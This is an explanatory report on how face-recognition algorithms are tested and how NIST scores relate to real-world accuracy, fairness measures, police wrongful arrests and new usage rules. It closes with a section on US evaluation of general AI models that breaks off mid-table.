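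Other changes could have narrowed the gaps too. A company that expands abroad may collect more varied training photographs for commercial reasons. Companies also faced pressure from journalists, civil liberties groups and customers. Nobody can separate these causes. Publication probably helped companies that wanted to fix the problem, but it did not make every company do so.

It is also hard to say how much of each gap is real. Error rates for narrow groups are less certain because the groups contain fewer people, and the ratio of two uncertain rates is more uncertain than either. Photographs filed under the wrong name may also inflate the gaps, if such mistakes are more common in some countries. But they can't plausibly explain the most extreme result, because about one in 50 pairs of supposedly different West African women would have to show the same woman. Klare told FAS that in practice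 the company finds a difference between racial groups of only about 1.5 times, but the company sells the software.

### Which algorithm is fairest?

Even with perfect data, the answer depends on how one summarizes the gaps. Here are false matches per million comparisons for two imaginary algorithms:

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Group 2 | 39 | 20 |
| Group 3 | 39 | 20 |
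| Group 4 | 39 | 60 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |
| Highest rate ÷ lowest rate | 13 | 3 |
| Highest rate ÷ geometric mean | 1.9 | 2.3 |

B looks much fairer by the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest, but A looks fairer by the ratio of the highest rate to the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four rates). A's highest rate is also lower than B's. People in group 4 would do better with A, while people in groups 2 and 3 would do better with B.

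The first ratio would also improve if A's developer made the software worse for group 1. Raising that group's error rate from 3 to 13 would lower the ratio from 13 to 3 without helping anyone. Conversely, if a developer halved every group's error rate, everyone would benefit but none of the ratios would improve.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists several such measures. An international standard published in 2024 requires two of them: the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Requiring both makes it harder for a vendor to report only the most flattering measure, but doesn't settle which algorithm to buy when the two measures rank algorithms differently. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners that found no single measure reliable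 enough to assess demographic bias.

For searches, the make-up of the gallery complicates the ranking further. One algorithm in NIST's search results has a false positive identification rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women. But the gallery holds 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which gives the software more chances to make a false match. After adjusting for this, the rate is roughly 60 times higher. NIST therefore also publishes an adjusted rate, and warns that the unadjusted one doesn't apply to other galleries.

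Grother and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had formally specified how large a gap between groups was tolerable in any use of biometrics. In 2022, Virginia's legislators required that variations be "minimal" but set no number. A buyer can avoid part of the problem by limiting false positives for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. NIST recommends choosing the threshold for the group with the most false positives. Every other group then falls below the limit too, but the system misses more matches for everyone.

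## Why does a high score not predict performance in use?

London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's results that their face-recognition software used a high-performing algorithm. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they still wanted to know how well it worked in operation, so they had the UK's national measurement institute test it. Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023) reports that the software, NEC's NeoFace V4, put the right person first in all of about 4,000 searches with good still photographs, but recognized the same people 89 percent of the time when they walked past police cameras in the street.

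Most of the drop in performance from the test on still photographs to the street test came from crowds, movement and cameras. The street test also applied a threshold, which the test on stills did not, but this explains almost none of the difference. At that threshold, the software would have lost at most 13 of the 4,000 searches with stills.

### Three kinds of test

The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical*, a guide for legislators, compares a technology test such as FRTE to testing a race car's engine. A scenario test, with volunteers in a staged setting, is like driving the car on a practice track, and an operational test, in real use, is like racing it.

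Errors are harder to measure in more realistic tests. NIST can give hundreds of algorithms exactly the same photographs, so differences in their scores come from the algorithms. A scenario test with a few hundred volunteers can't measure an error that happens once in a million comparisons. In an operational test, the evaluator often doesn't know who the people are, so can't tell which matches are right.

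Mansfield dealt with this problem by sending 405 volunteers, mostly hired extras and some police cadets, through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a badge after each walk, which produced a record of about 4,000 walks by people whose identity was known. The laboratory later ran the software on the video to compare the faces with about 178,000 police custody photographs. It discarded every match for a member of the public because nobody could check whether the match was correct.

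This was close to an operational test, but no officers reviewed the matches. The laboratory has since used the same recordings to test other companies' software, and it classifies those tests as technology evaluations.

### Photographs nobody posed for

NIST's best-known results come from carefully taken photographs. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right person in 99.9 percent of searches of 12 million mugshots. The few failures came from facial injuries and long-term aging. The National Academies warn that accuracy "falls off sharply" without a cooperative subject and standardized photography.

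NIST's own results show the drop in performance. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports how many of 105 search algorithms did well on each kind of photograph in April 2023, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.3 percent.

| Photograph searched | Mugshots in the gallery | Algorithms that did well |
|---|---|---|
| Mugshot | 1.6 million | 45 found over 99% of people |
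| Mugshot taken 12 or more years apart from the one in the gallery | 3 million | 3 found over 99% |
| Webcam picture | 1.6 million | 3 found over 99% |
| Profile | 1.6 million | 3 found over 90% |

A buyer who picked at random from the 45 algorithms in the first row had at best a one-in-15 chance of getting one that also passed 99 percent on webcam pictures. According to the Policing Project, even the best algorithm makes seven times as many errors on webcam-quality pictures as on good ones, and police often search with worse pictures, such as surveillance video stills.

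A poor picture usually lowers the similarity score between two photographs of the same person. In Mansfield's tests, the lowest-scoring correct matches typically involved reflections in the person's glasses, frames across the eyes, or shadows in the eye sockets. But poor pictures can also cause false matches. When the laboratory relaxed the software's settings to accept more faces from the London video, the software recognized more people, but some of the extra faces were blurry or turned away and more likely to match a stranger.

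A sharper camera helps only up to a point. The National Academies explain that algorithms typically shrink each face to a small square, often 112 pixels on a side, so they never use the finest detail. Developers also rarely train their software on images from the place where a customer will use it.

A buyer also can't simply reject photographs that get a low score from automatic quality-checking software, because strict screening would throw away some usable ones. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor quality scores do not always predict failed matches, based on tests by NIST, Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency.

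The perfect result on still photographs in the UK test also has limits. The photographers usually retook a picture if it was blurred or the person's eyes were shut, and they took all the pictures of each person within a day or two. Mansfield acknowledges that lower-quality images may give worse results. The test therefore provides little evidence about matching a grainy still to a ten-year-old custody photograph.

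### How gallery size multiplies errors

If comparisons are independent, the probability that the software falsely matches a person to none of the N strangers in a gallery is (1 − FMR)^N, so the FPIR is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. The table applies this formula to software that wrongly matches one in ten million pairs of different people.

| People in the gallery | Searches for an absent person that return a stranger |
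|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1.6 million | 15% |
| 12 million | 70% |
| 175 million | Nearly 100% |

The gallery in the last row is about as large as the FBI's. The software and its threshold are the same in every row, yet a threshold that works well for a city police department would be useless for the FBI. An operator with a large gallery has to raise the threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people who are in the gallery.

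When the FPIR is small, it grows roughly in proportion to the gallery. Mansfield used this rule to estimate the London system's false alert rate with a normal watchlist, the gallery of people police are looking for. Against 178,000 photographs, 0.3 percent of walks by people not on the list caused a false alert. A watchlist of 10,000 is about 18 times smaller, so the estimate is 0.017 percent, or one false alert for every 6,000 people.

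The formula assumes that one false match doesn't make another more likely, which isn't true of real faces. One of Mansfield's volunteers got high scores against five different people in the custody photographs, and the laboratory couldn't find out why. The photographs also included several pictures of some people, and a volunteer who resembles one picture of a stranger will probably resemble the others.

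An invented example shows when this matters. Suppose a tenth of the population has a false match rate of one in a million and nobody else is ever falsely matched. The average is still one in ten million. With 100,000 people in the gallery, the FPIR is 0.95 percent, almost the same as the formula gives. With 12 million, the FPIR is 10 percent instead of the formula's 70 percent, but people in the affected tenth match a stranger in almost every search.

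The formula also underestimates false matches if most people in the gallery share the age, sex and race of the person in the probe, because false matches are then more common than the average rate implies.

### Who is on the list and who walks past

NIST decides how many of its test searches are for people in the gallery, but a police force can't control how many people on its watchlist walk past a camera. That number largely determines how many of the force's alerts are correct.

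Even when a system's error rates stay the same, the share of its alerts that are right depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. At the London system's estimated error rates, a crowd of 30,000 produces about five false alerts. If 100 people in the crowd are on the watchlist, the system also finds 89 of them, so about 95 percent of its alerts are right. If only one is on the list, at most one alert in six is right.

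*Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025) cites an independent review of earlier Metropolitan Police trials, which could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. That is a poor result for the people the police might stop, but it isn't the software's error rate. Mansfield gives the false alert rate of earlier NeoFace versions as about one in 1,000 people. Even at that rate, most alerts will be wrong if very few people on the watchlist walk past.

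The make-up of the watchlist also affects who gets the false alerts. Mansfield estimated false alert rates for two imaginary watchlists, one matching the demographics of arrests in London and the other those in South Wales. At a low threshold, Black women had the highest rate with the London list, at one in 920. White men had the highest rate with the South Wales list, at one in 32,000, though that list was also a tenth the size. These estimates are rough because only a handful of volunteers had false matches, but they show why a buyer can't assume that the gaps between groups in NIST's data will reappear in its own system.

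Some people rarely appear in test data, so a system can have an excellent average score and still fail them every time. Schneier (2025), in *Failures in Face Recognition*, quotes WIRED's reporting on people with facial differences who could not use public services because face verification failed for them.

### When the camera is the problem

Homeland Security tests whole systems at a site in Maryland, in events it calls Biometric Technology Rallies. In 2022, 575 volunteers walked through each of four camera systems in groups of two and four while eight to ten other people passed by on either side. Each system had to take one good photograph of every person in the group, and ten algorithms then tried to identify the people in the photographs.

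The Bipartisan Policy Center reports that the best of the 40 combinations identified 97.4 percent of people and the median one 93 percent. The worst identified 64.4 percent in groups of two and 59.8 percent in groups of four. About 97 percent of the errors came from the cameras and 3 percent from the algorithms. Halving the algorithms' errors would therefore have removed 1.5 percent of all errors.

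When people were in groups of two, 17 of the 40 combinations of algorithm and camera system met the target of identifying more than 95 percent of them. Those 17 included nine of the ten algorithms but were all among the 20 combinations that used two of the four camera systems. No combination with the other two camera systems met the target, so a buyer who chose either of those systems would have missed it even with the best algorithm.

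Camera and algorithm errors can't be completely separated, because a better algorithm can sometimes recognize a face in a bad photograph, though not a person the camera never photographed. In the 2021 rally, 26 of 50 combinations identified more than 99 percent of the photographs they received. That measure leaves out anyone the camera missed, so it is closer to a NIST score. Only three combinations reached 99 percent when the volunteers wore masks.

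MeriTalk, a government technology publication, describes a similar pattern in tests of airport systems. One type of arrival gate successfully matched 97 percent of people aged 18 to 30 and more than 99 percent of people in other age groups. But a prototype for the TSA's PreCheck program had significant trouble capturing faces.

Crowds made people harder to recognize on the streets of London and Cardiff. The software recognized 91 percent of Mansfield's volunteers at quieter times and 85 percent at busier ones. On the most crowded day, it recognized 91 percent of those taller than 170 centimeters but only 77 percent of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. All the volunteers under 18 came that day, so it is hard to tell how much of the lower rate for young people was due to their age.

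In Cardiff, the temperature reached 33 °C and the cameras malfunctioned. Staff quickly installed a replacement without the usual adjustments, and the recognition rate fell significantly because faces in its images were smaller and less often turned toward the camera. The rate recovered after the laboratory changed the software's settings to accept such faces. An installer's mistake can thus reduce accuracy by more than the difference between two leading algorithms, and a test on stored photographs can't detect it.

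IPVM, a trade publication about security cameras, tested commercial products from eight vendors in 2023. It varied the camera tilt, the lighting and the direction from which people approached, and had people wear accessories or walk in groups. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* reports that accuracy often fell short of the 99 percent or more vendors claimed. Some products did well with small watchlists but struggled with a database of nearly 2,500 faces, far fewer than the 12 million in NIST's largest mugshot gallery. IPVM also agreed with Homeland Security that most errors arise in capturing the image.

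### The customer's threshold

The customer's threshold can change the result a great deal, even with the same camera and crowd. This table gives Mansfield's recognition rates for the street video. The last column applies the estimated false alert rates for a watchlist of 10,000 to the busiest day's crowd of 38,000.

| Threshold | People on the list recognized | False alerts in the crowd |
|---|---|---|
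| 0.56 | 94% | About 25 |
| 0.58 | 88% | About 10 |
| 0.60 | 85% | About 5 |
| 0.62 | 82% | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 2 |

At the default threshold of 0.60, the recognition rate rose from 85 to 89 percent when the laboratory relaxed the face-detection settings for the London video, but the servers could not have processed many more faces in real time. A customer therefore must choose several settings, and its hardware limits some of those choices.

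A low threshold also made the errors less evenly distributed across racial groups. At 0.56, 33 volunteers had false alerts, and 22 of them were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29 percent of the walks. At 0.60, so few people had false alerts that the test could not show a difference between groups. Mansfield told a parliamentary committee that the system shows bias if police run it at low thresholds but that they probably did not, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

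The same software can score very differently depending on its threshold, the minimum similarity score a photograph needs to be returned as a match. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec software used to search the UK's Police National Database. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in a gallery of about 180,000 photographs. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 99.91 percent of these searches. At a threshold of 0.9, the software returned no strangers but found the right person in only 91.9 percent of them. At 0.8, it returned a stranger in 9.9 percent of searches for Black women who were not in the gallery, compared with 0.04 percent of such searches for white people.

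The UK government plans to use an IDEMIA algorithm for its new matching service. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same photographs, the algorithm found everyone and returned no strangers at any threshold between 3052 and 3981. A better algorithm thus gives the customer a wider range of thresholds that work. That range would probably narrow with worse photographs, because correct matches would score lower.

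### How far the critics are right

Canmetin and colleagues argue that NIST's test doesn't predict accuracy in real conditions, even though it has become central to legitimizing face recognition around the world. They say that its photographs are too good and its galleries too small, and that benchmarks can fail to represent the people on whom police use the technology.

The first objection needs qualifying. The three researchers concede that 14 percent of NIST's images come from webcams, and NIST also publishes results for kiosk and profile photographs. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) covers degraded video taken outdoors, from more than 300 meters away and from raised cameras, as well as video from crowded places such as airports. NIST wanted to learn which algorithms work best and "whether any are viable" for each use.

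NIST has not claimed that its test certifies a system for use, as its no-endorsement notice makes clear. Much of the fault lies with vendors and buyers who quote the mugshot figure and ignore the results for harder images. But Canmetin and colleagues are right that even images from a webcam at a service desk are a poor substitute for images from a camera on a rainy street.

Whether NIST's largest mugshot gallery, with 12 million people, is big enough depends on the user. Few police departments have more than 12 million photographs, so it is big enough for most of them, but it is too small for the FBI or Clearview AI. Extrapolating the results to hundreds of millions of people is risky because the independence assumption matters most in large galleries.

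Their point about people also applies to the UK tests, which included few people aged 12 to 18 and none under 12. Yet Canmetin and colleagues note concerns that live face recognition has led police to stop schoolchildren.

The Policing Project considers NIST's testing insufficient for police use because NIST does not use the photographs and databases that a particular department searches, and does not test the officers who review the results. The group still wants legislators to require high NIST scores, across demographic groups, as a minimum for purchase. It would then add scenario tests by a state or federal laboratory to help agencies choose between products, and operational tests of every agency's system. Colorado's law, by contrast, excuses an agency from its operational test if the vendor takes part in NIST's testing.

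The group's plan is hard to carry out because there is no agreed method for operational tests. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that no independent body conducts and publishes such tests across a range of settings, and vendors and their customers often keep their own results private. A small department also can't measure a false alert rate of one in 6,000. But it could have volunteers walk past the camera a hundred times, enough to distinguish a system that recognizes 97 percent of people from one that recognizes 60 percent.

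Testing before purchase isn't enough either, because conditions change. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that the face recognition system U.S. Customs and Border Protection used for departing air passengers met its accuracy requirements in a 2019 operational test, but that the agency had not fully monitored the system's performance.

### Do other tests agree with NIST's rankings?

High scores do broadly predict performance on good photographs. NEC and IDEMIA, which have both held first place in NIST's searches of 12 million mugshots, had perfect scores in the UK tests without a threshold. Cognitec's software was almost perfect without a threshold but fell well behind IDEMIA's once the laboratory applied one. The results don't show which company is ahead now, because the test without a threshold was too easy to separate the leaders and NEC's version dates from 2022.

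Results from street video are less clear. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the recordings from 2022 to test software from another company, Corsight. Corsight's software recognized 89 percent of people on the watchlist, the same as NEC's. With a watchlist of 18,000, it made one false alert for every 5,700 people, about the same rate as NEC's software with a watchlist of 10,000. Matching that rate with a larger watchlist suggests Corsight's software is better, but the difference could be chance, because only three volunteers had false alerts with it and seven with NEC's.

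The two products also performed worst on different days. NEC's lowest rate was 83 percent, on Oxford Street on July 16. Corsight's was 84 percent, on the same street on July 7, when NEC's rate was 90 percent. A buyer therefore can't account for street conditions by subtracting a fixed amount from every algorithm's NIST score.

NIST ranks algorithms, while the Homeland Security rallies rank combinations of a camera and an algorithm, and IPVM ranks finished products. Neither the rallies nor IPVM's tests contradict NIST's ranking, but both show that it may matter little once a camera is involved. IPVM's results also suggest lower accuracy than NIST's, perhaps because some of the products use lighter software than companies send to NIST.

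### Testing in stages at the border

In October 2025, CBP asked Homeland Security's researchers for a way to confirm that people had left the country on foot. The researchers followed almost the same three steps that the sponsors of FRVT 2000 had recommended to buyers.

*DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) reports that six companies were invited to demonstrate their technology at the Maryland site in early 2026. Homeland Security chose three systems, two from NEC and one from Paravision and AiFi. It then built a replica of the crossing, where the companies could install and test their prototypes.

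That spring, the companies took their systems to the Progreso International Bridge in Texas. They mounted cameras at several heights and photographed people by day and after dark, including some with hats, sunglasses and umbrellas. NEC says it captured high-quality images of thousands of pedestrians a day. The companies paid their own costs, which large suppliers can afford more easily than small ones. This arrangement may therefore reduce the number of competitors in a way that NIST's free test does not.

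Larry Panetta, who runs CBP's biometrics program, said the image capture "exceeded expectations in both day and night conditions". This is encouraging, since capture caused nearly all the errors in the 2022 rally, but Panetta didn't say how many travelers the system matched correctly. In an earlier trial on the southwest border, face and iris matching of pedestrians had not reached a "satisfactory" level, according to an internal CBP document from December 2016 described in Biometric Update's *Internal CBP document shows matches in initial biometric pedestrian border checks*.

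## What went wrong when people acted on matches?

Police in the United States have arrested at least 15 people after face recognition pointed to the wrong person. In the best-documented cases, the software produced a list of similar faces, as its makers intended. Officers and witnesses, whom NIST doesn't test, then treated the similarity as proof.

### How Detroit police came to arrest Robert Williams

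The arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020 was the first such US case to become public, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Williams sued, and the lawsuit produced sworn testimony about the search. The details of the detectives' work come from the *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the ACLU filed for Williams. Detroit settled in 2024, so no jury ruled on those details.

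In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above and at a distance, and a baseball cap shaded his face. Five months later a detective requested a face-recognition search using a blurry still from the footage. Detroit's police had no policy on face recognition at the time, and the Michigan State Police examiners who ran the search used their own judgment about whether a photograph was good enough. Both agencies could have learned from NIST's results for poor photographs that this one was risky to use, but neither had a rule that would have stopped the search.

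In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023), the manager of the state's face-recognition unit explained the search. The system compared the still with about 50 million photographs, including mugshots and driver's license photos, using one algorithm from Rank One and one from NEC. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. The agency had set no minimum score, so the lists would have been just as long if all the matches had been weak.

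Williams's expired license photo was ninth on Rank One's list. He wasn't on NEC's list, and his newer license photo did not come up as a likely match. A third search, of the FBI's gallery, returned nothing, and nobody at the agency asked why.

An algorithm test could have exposed part of this problem, but only if it covered the software Michigan was using. Howard believed that the state had used NEC's algorithm since 2001 without ever paying for updates, so the high scores of NEC's newer algorithms did not apply to it. The state later replaced the NEC algorithm with one from Cognitec, partly because of NIST's results. Rank One's algorithm updated automatically, and Howard could not tell which of two versions had searched for Williams. A test of the versions Michigan used, run on security-camera stills, would have shown how often the right person is missing from the list, but not whether the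 thief was in the database.

In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner who picked Williams from the list says she then compared the nose, ears, lips, facial hair and other features in the two photographs and found enough similarities to name him as a lead. Coulson answered "Nothing" when asked what she did about his absence from NEC's list.

Coulson usually compares about 25 candidates if the photograph is clear and up to about 150 if it is poor. This makes sense, because a poor photograph can push the right person down the list, but it also gives the examiner more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an examiner correctly rejects 99 of every 100 wrong faces, the right person isn't on the list, and each decision is independent. The chance of accepting at least one wrong face is

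After 25 faces: 1 − 0.99^25 = 22%

After 150 faces: 1 − 0.99^150 = 78%

The examiner is probably also less accurate on each face when the photograph is poor, since blur hides facial marks. The National Academies note that human reviewers value high-resolution images because a mark that appears in only one of two photographs can rule out a match.

A senior colleague approved the lead, but Coulson had sent her only the final report, without the two lists. The unit reports at most one candidate, so Detroit's detectives received a single name, without a score or the other candidates. The report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification, but a detective who knew that Williams was ninth on one list and missing from the other might have taken the warning more seriously.

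NIST's test can't reveal mistakes by examiners, but an agency could test its examiners by giving them searches with known answers, including many in which the right person is absent, and counting the false leads. Howard testified that her unit had started, probably after 2019, asking police departments whether its leads turned out to be correct, but that many never replied.

People, not software, made the remaining mistakes. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but the company did not want to make its employees appear in court. A second detective therefore showed six photographs, including Williams's current license photo, to a security contractor who had only watched the video. The contractor already knew that face recognition had produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still from the footage and picked Williams.

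The detective requested a warrant the same day. He called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the warrant.

Police arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The officers who questioned him realized he was the wrong man when he held the picture next to his face. The detective had never checked where Williams was during the theft. Williams had been driving home from work, outside Detroit.

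### Why a second look adds so little

The examiner, her colleague and the contractor all checked whether Williams looked like the man in the video. But the software had already selected him for that resemblance. His photograph ranked ninth out of about 50 million, so a close resemblance was likely even though he was innocent. To test the lead, police needed a different kind of evidence, such as fingerprints from the store or a record of where he had been.

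The ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) applies this argument to the line-up used against Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for a carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. An algorithm had selected her as a lookalike, while an officer had chosen the other five photographs by hand, so those five people probably looked less like the culprit. A witness who picks the closest face in such a line-up will usually pick the suspect, even if the suspect is innocent. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed line-ups of this kind.

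In April 2019, shortly after the Williams search, Detroit had introduced rules under which a second examiner had to review each lead and a search result did not count as a positive identification. These rules did not prevent Woodruff's arrest, because a detective could still combine a lead with a line-up and ask for a warrant.

In several other cases, police overlooked or did not wait for evidence that could have cleared the suspect. Most of these details come from Yu and Wessler.

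| Person arrested | Police force that sought the arrest | Evidence that pointed to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint results, which police did not wait for |
| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | Eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps, 2025 | Fargo, North Dakota | Lived in Tennessee and had never been to North Dakota |

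Police made wrongful arrests after bad line-ups long before face recognition existed, so poor detective work explains part of these cases. But a search of millions of faces can produce a suspect police would otherwise never have considered.

Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail after face recognition linked her to a series of bank frauds there. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to an e-mail list of police and private investigators, and somebody on the list ran it through face recognition and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face-recognition software, but told police in two others only that someone had recognized her. Officers compared the photographs, thought they looked similar, and obtained warrants.

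The investigator did not tell the police who had run the search or how. A minimum score like Virginia's might not have protected Kimberlee Williams, because the Maryland police received the match from someone outside their departments.

### Matches outside police investigations

Store employees can act on a match immediately, without a warrant or a trained examiner. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. FAS reports that employees confronted customers because of false matches, made some of them leave, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

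The FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The company had used poor photographs, given employees too little training, and deployed the system without proper safeguards. It had also installed the system mainly in disproportionately non-white neighborhoods. False positive rates were higher in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

Rite Aid could have learned from an algorithm test that its software might make more false matches among Black and Asian customers, but not that its photographs were poor or its employees unprepared. A more accurate algorithm would have made fewer false matches, but some communities would still have been exposed to more of them than others because of the stores Rite Aid chose.

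Immigration and Customs Enforcement also uses face recognition to identify people and determine their immigration status. FAS warns that a false match could lead officers to detain or deport a US citizen. As with police, the risk depends partly on whether officers look for other evidence before acting on a match.

### How common are wrongful arrests?

Yu and Wessler, who work for the ACLU, list 14 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States between February 2019 and August 2025 and name each person arrested. Their list does not include a fifteenth person, Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

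Other counts are lower. The Washington Post had found at least eight cases by January 2025, according to the OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), and FAS counted at least nine in March 2026. All these counts include only cases that had become public, so the true number is probably higher. The ACLU's brief cites another Washington Post investigation, in which the newspaper obtained records from police departments in 15 states on more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition. Police routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used the technology, and defendants who don't know about a search can't report that it produced a false match.

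Police dispute some of the cases. In Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*, they point out that two witnesses also picked Robert Dillon, who is on the ACLU's list, from a set of similar photographs. The match was therefore not the only evidence, but the line-up may have had the same flaw as Woodruff's. Biometric Update's *US law enforcement dispenses ammo to facial recognition critics* reports that New York's police department denies making false arrests based on face-recognition matches.

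Calculating an error rate requires a complete count of wrongful arrests and the total number of arrests that followed a face-recognition search. FAS reports that New York's police made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology. Dividing the ACLU's 14 cases by that number would not give an error rate, because the 14 are known mistakes from across the country, while the 2,878 are all such arrests in one city.

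Detroit is a rare case in which the numbers of searches and wrongful arrests come from the same department. Its police made 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one of them led to Woodruff's wrongful arrest. That is at least one wrongful arrest per 100 searches that year, but a single case is too few to estimate the usual rate, and the count leaves out any mistakes that never became public.

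Face recognition has also helped police find suspects and missing people. FAS reports that London's Metropolitan Police made 100 arrests using mounted cameras, including one of a suspected kidnapper, and that police in New Delhi identified almost 3,000 missing children. These are substantial benefits, although the figures don't show how many of the arrests were justified or how many of these people the police would have found anyway. Police could keep much of the benefit if they checked each lead before making an arrest.

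### New rules for using a match

Detroit agreed to require such checks in its June 2024 settlement with Williams. The city also paid him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) lists the new rules, several of which address specific mistakes in his case:

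- Police may not hold a line-up based only on a face-recognition lead. They first need independent, reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
- A lead and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest warrant. The detective has to document other evidence, and two supervisors have to approve the request.
- Police have to record the quality of the photograph they searched with. They also have to record how many other photographs of the suspect were in the database but did not come up as possible matches.
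- Officers may not tell a witness that face recognition produced a lead. Witnesses see one photograph at a time and state how confident they are.
- If prosecutors charge anyone in a case that involved face recognition, police have to give them the records of the search.

The settlement also requires training and a review of cases since 2017, and a federal court can enforce it for four years. The settlement's rules would have helped Williams more than a higher NIST score for either algorithm, because they would have required police to find evidence against him that didn't depend on his appearance.

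Biometric Update reports that Detroit's face-recognition searches fell significantly in 2024. The ACLU's list includes no arrest by Detroit police after Woodruff's, which is encouraging, but fewer searches mean fewer opportunities for mistakes. The stricter rules may also have led police to miss some useful leads.

Indiana has passed a law with a similar protection, and more than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of face recognition, according to Yu and Wessler. Elsewhere, written policies have not always been enough. Police policy in Florence, Kentucky, allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads, but Osorio alleges that a detective relied on it alone to arrest him.

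In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's lawsuit to proceed. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which can protect officials from paying damages.

Angela Lipps spent about six months in jail after a false face-recognition match and is suing Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months* that she accuses police of treating the match as sufficient grounds for arrest, without corroborating evidence. If such lawsuits succeed, police departments will have a financial reason to make sure officers check their leads.

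## How are governments tying AI evaluations to purchasing and release?

NIST publishes its face-recognition scores, and the FBI and Virginia set requirements for those scores in public documents. As of December 2026, the US government's evaluations of advanced AI models are tied less closely and less visibly to what agencies buy and what developers release. NIST publishes some test results for these models, but no purchasing rule is known to use them. Agencies that buy language models must ask the vendor for documents, but these need not include a government test result. A voluntary program assesses models' hacking ability before release under rules the White House has not published. In June, the government used its power over exports to make one developer withdraw two models.

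NIST's testing division measures how well AI models do useful tasks, while its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) looks for dangerous capabilities and security flaws in them. CAISSI was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took its present name in 2026.

### A public test of useful skills

In July 2026 the testing division launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), the closest equivalent to FRTE for general AI models. According to the AITE road map (NIST, 2026), NIST will test models on sequestered data and post each named model's scores, with measures of uncertainty, on a public leaderboard. Participation is voluntary, and NIST repeats its usual notice that a result is not an endorsement.

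Unlike FRTE, AITE invites any organization to supply a dataset and a task. In return, the supplier learns how well leading models do that task on its data. This could give some buyers a much more relevant result than a general benchmark would. But a supplier also knows the answers, so NIST will have to make sure that no supplier helps develop one of the models.

NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three initial tasks. In each, the model receives text and an image and answers in text.

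| Task | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to control quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking differences between a person's DNA and a reference genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognizing public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function combines missed events and false alarms into one number. In its usual form, it is

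cost = (cost of a miss × miss rate × share of images with an event) + (cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate × share of images without one)

Whoever designs the test chooses the two penalties, and that choice can determine which model scores better. Suppose that one image in 100 shows an emergency and that the penalty for a false alarm is 1. The figures for these two models are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
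|---|---|---|
| Emergencies missed | 10% | 4% |
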